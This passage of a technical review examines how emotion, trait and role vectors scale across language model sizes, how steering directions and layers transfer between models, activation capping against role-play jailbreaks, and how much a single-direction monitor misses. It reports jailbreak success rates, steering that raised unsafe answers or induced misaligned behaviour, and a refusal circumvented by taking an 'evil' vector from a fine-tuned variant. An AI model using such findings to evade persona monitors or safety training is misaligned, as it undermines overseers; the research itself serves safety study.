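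Increases in participation ratio also do not closely track increases in hidden size. From 9B to 27B, hidden size grows by only 29%, but the base models' participation ratio rises by 1.05, more than twice as much as in the step up to 9B. In the tuned models, the participation ratio rises by about the same amount in both steps.

The small error estimates show that these particular models differ, but they don't establish that dimensionality grows with hidden size, because the sample for any claim about size is only three models. Three values fall in a given order one time in six by chance, and the tuned models are not an independent replication because each was tuned from the corresponding base model.

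The choice of layer adds some uncertainty. In the 2B base model, the correlation between the second component and human ratings of arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. That 0.16 change is almost as large as the difference between the 2B and 27B models. Variance shares may differ less between layers than this correlation does, but averaging over several layers would be a safer way to compare model sizes.

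The first component's share may not keep falling as models get larger. It is about the same in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as in Gemma 2 27B, although Claude probably has far more than 27 billion parameters (Anthropic has not published its size). The comparison is loose, because Sofroniew and colleagues used their own set of stories and the layers may not correspond.

### The role counts of 4, 8 and 19

The counts that Lu and colleagues obtained from role vectors in three larger models appear to show much faster growth with width.

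| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Role vectors | Components for 70%, roles | Components for 70%, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 46 | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The models rank in the same order by role count as they do by hidden size, depth and parameter count. Even if size matters, the table cannot show which of these three measures matters.

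The steps are also implausibly large for an effect of width. Qwen 3 32B is 11% wider than Gemma 2 27B but needs twice as many components. At the rate in Hollowell's emotion data, 11% more width would add about 3% more components. Differences in model family and training are more likely to explain the gap.

The number of role vectors could matter too. Roles that supplied two vectors add variation along the main axis, so a model with many such pairs may need fewer components to reach 70%. Llama has the fewest vectors and needs the most components, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

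For traits, dimensionality shows no sign of growing between hidden sizes of 3,584 and 5,120. The trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen need no more components than Geng and colleagues' did in the narrower Qwen2.5-7B, although the trait lists differ.

### Clearer emotions without more dimensions

Some studies find that larger models represent emotions more clearly, which is not the same as using more dimensions. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to sort about 400,000 short, Reddit-style texts into six emotions and a neutral class. The probes were small neural networks that read the last token's hidden state at the final layer. For comparison, they also asked each model to name the emotion. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

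| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2 | 76.8 |

Probe accuracy rises with size in both families, though by only half a point between the two larger Llama models. The emotions also form tighter clusters in the larger models, but in plots of the probe's seven output probabilities, not of the activations. Seven probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in at most six dimensions, whatever the model's hidden size.

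A probe's accuracy can improve without any new direction. Suppose joy and sadness are centred at 1 and −1 on a single line. If the examples scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off classifies 84% of them correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it classifies 98% correctly, still using only one dimension. A wider model also gives the probe more inputs, which could raise its accuracy even if the model represented emotion in the same way.

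Hollowell checked separability in Gemma 2 by assigning new stories to the nearest of the 171 emotion averages. From 2B to 27B, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points in the base models and fell by 0.3 in the tuned ones. In that family, the emotion vectors spread over more directions without becoming much easier to tell apart. Zhang and Zhong's results are therefore not evidence for or against growth in dimensionality.

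Evidence from model outputs also doesn't establish that dimensionality grows with hidden size. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found more complex hierarchies of emotions in larger models, such as Llama 3.1 405B. The hierarchies come from the probabilities that models assign to emotion words, and a model could produce a more complex hierarchy without using more internal dimensions.

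Estimates of dimensionality can depend more on how distance is measured than on the model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B, more than twice Hollowell's figure for 171 emotions in the same model. It defines the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate them. In Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy was above 90% at every layer, so most pairs were almost equally far apart. Twenty points at exactly equal distances have a participation ratio of 19, the maximum possible, so a ratio of 17 could mean only that the classifiers were close to perfect accuracy. In Mistral 7B, where average accuracy ranged from about 55% to 89%, the ratio was 9 to 14 for 16 emotions, although Mistral's residual stream is wider than Gemma's.

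### The missing trait experiment

A direct test would extract the same traits from several sizes of one model family. Qwen2.5 would suit both this question and the one about layers. If width matters, the participation ratio should rise between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same depth but different widths, and stay level between the 14B and 32B models, which have the same width but different depths. If overall size matters, the ratio should rise in both comparisons.

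The expected differences are small. Geng and colleagues measured a participation ratio of 5.2 for traits in the 7B model. If the ratio grows as fast for traits as it does for emotions in Gemma 2, it would be about 4.1 in the 1.5B model and 6.5 in the 72B model. To detect a difference of about one dimension, researchers would need to repeat the calculation on many random subsets of traits, with near-synonyms removed, at several layers of each model.

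Noise could imitate the effect. Small models follow persona instructions less reliably, so fewer of their answers would pass the judge, and averaging over fewer answers raises the count. Using the same number of answers per trait in every model would reduce the problem. Researchers could also split each trait's answers into two halves, giving vectors $\mathbf{v}_i^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i^{(2)}$ for trait $i$. After subtracting the average vector from each half, they would compute the components from

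$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{v}_i^{(1)}\,\bigl(\mathbf{v}_i^{(2)}\bigr)^{\!\top}.$$

Random variation in one half is unrelated to that in the other, so it tends to cancel out. Running every model on a shared set of answers, as well as on its own, would also help. If the count rose only for the models' own answers, the larger models might be writing more varied characters.

This design counts the dimensions that all traits span together. Testing whether a single trait uses more dimensions in wider models requires several vectors for that trait. For sycophancy, these could come from flattering a poor essay, accepting a false claim and abandoning a correct answer under pressure. If these vectors are further apart in wider models, and steering with the parts they do not share produces different kinds of sycophancy, then sycophancy uses more dimensions in those models.

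Finally, the extra dimensions would have to help identify a trait or change behaviour. For emotions, Hollowell proposes predicting the emotion of new examples from the leading components alone, from the remaining ones alone, and from the same number of components in every model. Researchers could do the same for traits and then steer along the later components. If those components do neither, a higher count in a larger model would not be a reason for developers to monitor more directions.

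## Do layers and directions carry over from small to large models?

The arrangement of traits relative to one another carries over from small to large models better than the trait directions themselves or the layer numbers. A direction can carry over once a fitted map translates it into the larger model's coordinates, though it often loses some of its effect. The small model's layer number is only a rough guide to where to search in the larger one. None of the three guarantees that steering will change the larger model's behaviour in the same way.

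### Carrying over the layer

Proportional remapping keeps the relative depth fixed. If the small model has $L_S$ layers and the large one $L_T$, layer $\ell_S$ corresponds to

$$\ell_T = \ell_S \times \frac{L_T}{L_S},$$

rounded to a whole number. *Persona Non Grata* compares the safety of personas created by prompts with that of personas created by steering. It steers Llama 3.1 8B at layers 8 to 15 of 32 and remaps those layers for models with 32 to 64. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, layer 8 becomes 15.5 and layer 15 becomes 29.1, so the band should run from about layer 16 to layer 29.

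The formula in the paper's appendix instead picks eight evenly spaced layers from the range with available vectors, which is layers 20 to 45 in Gemma 3 27B. This gives layers 20, 23, 26, 29, 33, 36, 39 and 42, at relative depths of 0.32 to 0.68 rather than the intended 0.25 to 0.47. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, like Llama, so a proportional rule would keep layers 8 to 15, but the appendix formula picks every second layer from 8 to 22.

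A proportional rule assumes that the best relative depth is the same in every model family and at every size, but it differs between Llama and Qwen and may shift in larger models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that layer 20 of 36 (a relative depth of 0.56) was most often the best layer for steering Qwen3-8B. Feng and colleagues also found layer 20 best in Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. Scaling their result proportionally would have predicted layer 26 for Qwen3-8B.

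One match is little reason to prefer using the same layer index in models of different sizes. *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) matches layer $n$ of a large model to layer $n$ of a small one and reports better performance in the small model, but it leaves finding the right mapping to future work.

The steering results in *Persona Non Grata* can't show whether its remapped layers were good ones. Steered personas gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 10.8% in Gemma 3 27B and 3.5% in Qwen3.5-27B. But every model received vectors of length 1 with a coefficient of 1, and the scale of activations differs between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. If Gemma 3 27B is similar to the 12B model, a vector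 of length 1 would have almost no effect on it. Its unsafe rate is consistent with this, since it already gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of requests with a neutral persona prompt and no steering.

### Translating a direction

A vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates and one from the 27B model has 4,608, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would not help, because even in two models of equal width, a given coordinate in one has no particular relation to the same coordinate in the other.

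Researchers instead fit a map between the two spaces, using items that both models represent. Hollowell did this for the 171 emotions in Gemma 2 with a deliberately rigid map, which can only rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors and rescale it by a single factor. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the vector for emotion $i$ in the smaller model and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the vector in the larger one, the fit chooses the scale $s$ and the matrix $Q$ that minimise

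$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{y}_i - s\,Q\,\mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I.$$

Suppose a small model represents joy as (1, 0) and calm as (0, 1), and a large model represents them as (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The linear map that fits both pairs sends $(a, b)$ to $(0, 2a, 2b)$. If contentment is (0.6, 0.8) in the small model, the map predicts (0, 1.2, 1.6) in the large one. This prediction is correct only if contentment in the large model is also 0.6 times joy plus 0.8 times calm.

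Hollowell split the emotions into five groups, fitted the map on four of them and predicted the vectors in the fifth, repeating this until every emotion had a prediction. Each prediction's score was the rank of the correct emotion among all 171 vectors in the target model, ordered by closeness to the prediction. With the map from the 2B to the 27B base model, every emotion ranked first, and the median cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.972. The median rank was also 1 in all fifteen pairs of Gemma 2 models, twelve of which pair models of different sizes, and only one of the 2,565 predictions missed.

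The emotions therefore have nearly the same arrangement in all three sizes, but much of this similarity could come from the vocabulary of the stories, which were the same for every model. Maps fitted on averages of the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer, also ranked every held-out emotion first. Hollowell then built one model's vectors from half of the story topics and the other model's from the remaining half. The maps still worked, but simple word counts, with no fitted map, did as well and matched about 88% of the emotions.

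A map fitted on emotions is also reliable only for directions that are combinations of the emotion vectors. If part of a carelessness vector lies outside their span, the fit doesn't determine where that part should go. The test compares positions without steering, so it doesn't show whether a translated vector would change the larger model's behaviour.

### Does a translated direction still steer?

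To translate any direction, researchers can fit a map on the activations of both models as they process the same ordinary text, so that $\mathbf{h}_T \approx M\mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{b}$. A steering push $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between two activations, so the offset $\mathbf{b}$ cancels:

$$\bigl(M(\mathbf{h}_S + \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \mathbf{b}\bigr) - \bigl(M\mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{b}\bigr) = M\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

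*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes steering large models with vectors translated from small ones in this way, but its formula keeps the offset, which adds the same extra vector to every translated direction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) leaves the offset out. It moves vectors that change the language of a model's answers from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (relative depth 0.77) to layer 33 of the 9B model (0.79). The translated vectors worked about as well as the 9B model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.

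*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, but it studies a reasoning habit instead of a character trait. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and recheck their work. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that discourages this habit, translated it into three larger Qwen3 models, and measured how much shorter their answers to 400 mathematics problems became.

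| Qwen3 model | Layer | Relative depth | Strength | Tokens saved, direction from 1.7B | Tokens saved, model's own difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 30.2% | – |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| 30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| 235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 35.1% | – |

Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so the maps do not explain the shorter answers. The direction and relative depth carried over well, but Vitenko had to tune the strength for each model. A small sweep of the 8B model gives the proportional rule some support. Layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, while layer 18, halfway through the model, had too weak an effect.

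The translated direction beat the larger models' own difference in means, but this does not show that translation loses nothing, because Vitenko made the two kinds of direction differently. The translated one came from edited text descriptions of the 1.7B model's activations. When Vitenko instead translated an ordinary difference in means from the 1.7B model to the 8B model, that direction saved 22.0% of tokens, compared with 26.7% for the 8B model's own. The maps also lose some information, since translating activations into the 1.7B model's space and back preserved 58% of their variation in the 8B model and 69% in the 30B model. On competition problems, steering with the main direction lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

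Translation may preserve reading better than steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A probe $\mathbf{w}$ needs the reverse map, $\mathbf{h}_S \approx M'\mathbf{h}_T + \mathbf{b}'$, because a probe produces a score from an activation:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_S \approx (M'^{\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{h}_T + \text{constant}.$$

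Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Translated differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the study's criteria. The maps also fitted the test material less well than the neutral text used to build them.

Vectors can be transferred between versions of the same model without a map, because further training largely preserves the coordinates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took trait vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of Apertus-8B and used them to steer the finished, instruction-tuned model. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector directly from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the "evil" answers that the extraction method requires. They took the vector from a fine-tuned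 variant instead, and it worked in the original model.

A small model may also lack a direction that a larger model has. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied a direction for giving in rather than holding to an answer, in eight models from two families. It reports that the direction emerges in larger models, though its test of the smallest, Qwen 0.5B, was too weak to show that the direction is absent there. It also notes that Meta made its small Llama models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Directions could therefore match across sizes in that family because the small models inherited them, and a small model trained independently might match less well.

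### The same arrangement, different behaviour

The main evidence on how character trait vectors are arranged relative to each other comes from *Persona Non Grata*, which computed the cosine similarities between Big Five vectors in four models. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models, most strongly between the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5, but five traits form only ten pairs. For Hollowell's emotions, the similarities across 14,535 pairs agreed at above 0.99 (measured as a cosine) in all nine comparisons between Gemma 2 models. The broadest axis of role vectors is also nearly the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

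Two models can arrange their trait vectors in the same way and still respond differently to steering. Applying the same rotation $R$ to every trait vector preserves their similarities to one another, because $(R\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot(R\mathbf{v}_j) = \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$, but it can completely change their overlap with directions that are not rotated, such as the one for refusing harmful requests.

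That overlap may explain a strange result in Llama 3.1 8B, where the conscientiousness vector points away from refusal more than any other trait vector does. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of harmful requests when prompted to adopt a conscientious and agreeable persona, and to 81.8% when steered towards the same persona. Steering towards this persona produced 60.0% unsafe answers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although 28.8% of that model's answers were already unsafe in the neutral condition. In QwQ-32B, a Qwen-family model of the same size, steered personas averaged 9.3% and this one did not stand out. A trait vector's effect on behaviour therefore does not always carry over, even between models of the same size.

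### Activation capping in two larger models

Lu and colleagues tested where to intervene in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with a method they call activation capping. They had found that emotional or philosophical conversations can draw a model away from its default assistant character, and that harmful answers then become more likely. Capping stops the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a floor $\tau$:

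$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell - \mathbf{v}_\ell\,\min(\mathbf{h}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{v}_\ell - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is the axis at layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3\mathbf{v}_\ell$ and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and the formula changes nothing, whereas ordinary steering would change the activations in both cases.

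Capping had useful effects only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once. They tried runs of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at different depths and with four floors. They scored each setting on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around safety training, in this case by telling the model to play a harmful character. They also tested each setting on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

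Capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama gave the best trade-off, with the floor at the 25th percentile of previously recorded projections. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. Lu and colleagues chose the settings on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat optimistic. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% succeeding. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and Llama from endorsing a user's suicidal remarks.

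The capped layers, at relative depths of 0.72 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.70 to 0.89 in Llama, come well after the middle layer that Lu and colleagues used to analyse persona space. Adding the axis at a middle layer also reduced harmful answers, but Lu and colleagues chose the capping layers to preserve the model's abilities as well as change its behaviour. Late changes may harm those abilities less because less computation follows them. That would also explain why the capped layers in Llama 3.3 70B are much later than the layer where Hao and colleagues' multiple-choice steering peaked in Llama 3 70B.

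Proportional remapping works well between these two models. It maps Qwen's layers 46 to 53 to about layers 58 to 66 in an 80-layer model, inside the band that worked best in Llama. Using the same layer numbers would miss that band entirely. However, this evidence covers only one direction, and Lu and colleagues searched in steps of two layers in Qwen and four in Llama.

### What a single-direction monitor misses

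Monitoring a larger model along one translated direction costs little if the trait uses only that direction. Suppose instead that a trait uses three orthogonal directions of length 1, $\mathbf{u}_1$, $\mathbf{u}_2$ and $\mathbf{u}_3$, and that a conversation shifts the activations equally along all of them. The shift is $\boldsymbol{\delta} = a(\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2 + \mathbf{u}_3)$, and its length is $a\sqrt{3}$. A monitor that tracks only $\mathbf{u}_1$ registers a shift of $a$, so the fraction it detects is

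$$\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{u}_1}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert} = \frac{a}{a\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

The monitor registers 58% of the shift's length. With $k$ directions, it registers $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the length, or 71% for two and 45% for five. The median translation error in Hollowell's test from 2B to 27B would reduce a monitor's reading by only about 3%.

A monitor that tracks the average of the three directions would register all of this shift, but only 58% of a shift along $\mathbf{u}_1$ alone. A difference in means has this weakness if it is built from answers that mix several forms of a trait and a real conversation brings out just one.

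The loss matters more once ordinary variation is included. Suppose activations vary normally and independently along each direction with a standard deviation of 1, the shift has a length of 3, and each monitor raises a false alarm 2.3% of the time. A monitor on $\mathbf{u}_1$ then catches 39% of the equal shifts, one that tracks the total length across all three directions catches 60%, and one on exactly the right combination catches 84%. Tracking extra directions helps, but it also adds noise, so they are worth tracking only if they carry enough of the trait.

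### Which kinds of model have researchers tested?

Lu and colleagues studied three dense models, in which every token uses all of the weights, and turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. Other studies have since covered mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer, and reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. One of these studies, *Steering at the Source* (2026), steers personas through the attention step instead of the whole residual stream.

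| Model | Type | What researchers steered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | Persona traits | *Steering at the Source* |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture-of-experts, reasoning | Traits from a list of 53 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mixture-of-experts, reasoning | Habit of double-checking | Vitenko |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | Reasoning personas | Herrmann and colleagues |
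| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | Reasoning | Big Five traits | *Persona Non Grata* |

Trait steering clearly works in some mixture-of-experts models, but results from dense models may not predict the details. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention steering was most effective at layers 27, 32 and 39 of 48, and which of these worked best depended on the trait. Zeng and colleagues could steer 16 of 19 general traits in the dense Qwen3-8B but only 7 in the mixture-of-experts gpt-oss-20b. Those two models also differ in developer and training, so architecture may not explain the gap.

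In reasoning models, steering can change the chain of thought as well as the answer. When Herrmann and colleagues steered the 14B DeepSeek model towards an "arbiter" persona partway through a problem, it committed to a solution and stopped reasoning. gpt-oss-20b sometimes still refused when steered with the borrowed "evil" vector, and those refusals appeared inside its chain of thought.

There is much less research on frontier models. Hollowell reports that Sofroniew and colleagues induced misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 frontier model, by steering it with emotion vectors. They read those vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model but did not disclose how many layers it has. OpenAI's toxic persona experiments on GPT-4o come closer to studying character, but they used sparse autoencoder latents and targeted broad misalignment.

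Evidence on more recent systems mostly comes from their outputs. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations. The amount of drift varied widely, and neither model family nor the use of reasoning predicted it. Because the benchmark scores behaviour rather than activations, it can't show whether the drift follows anything like the Assistant Axis. For closed models, only the developers have the access needed to check.
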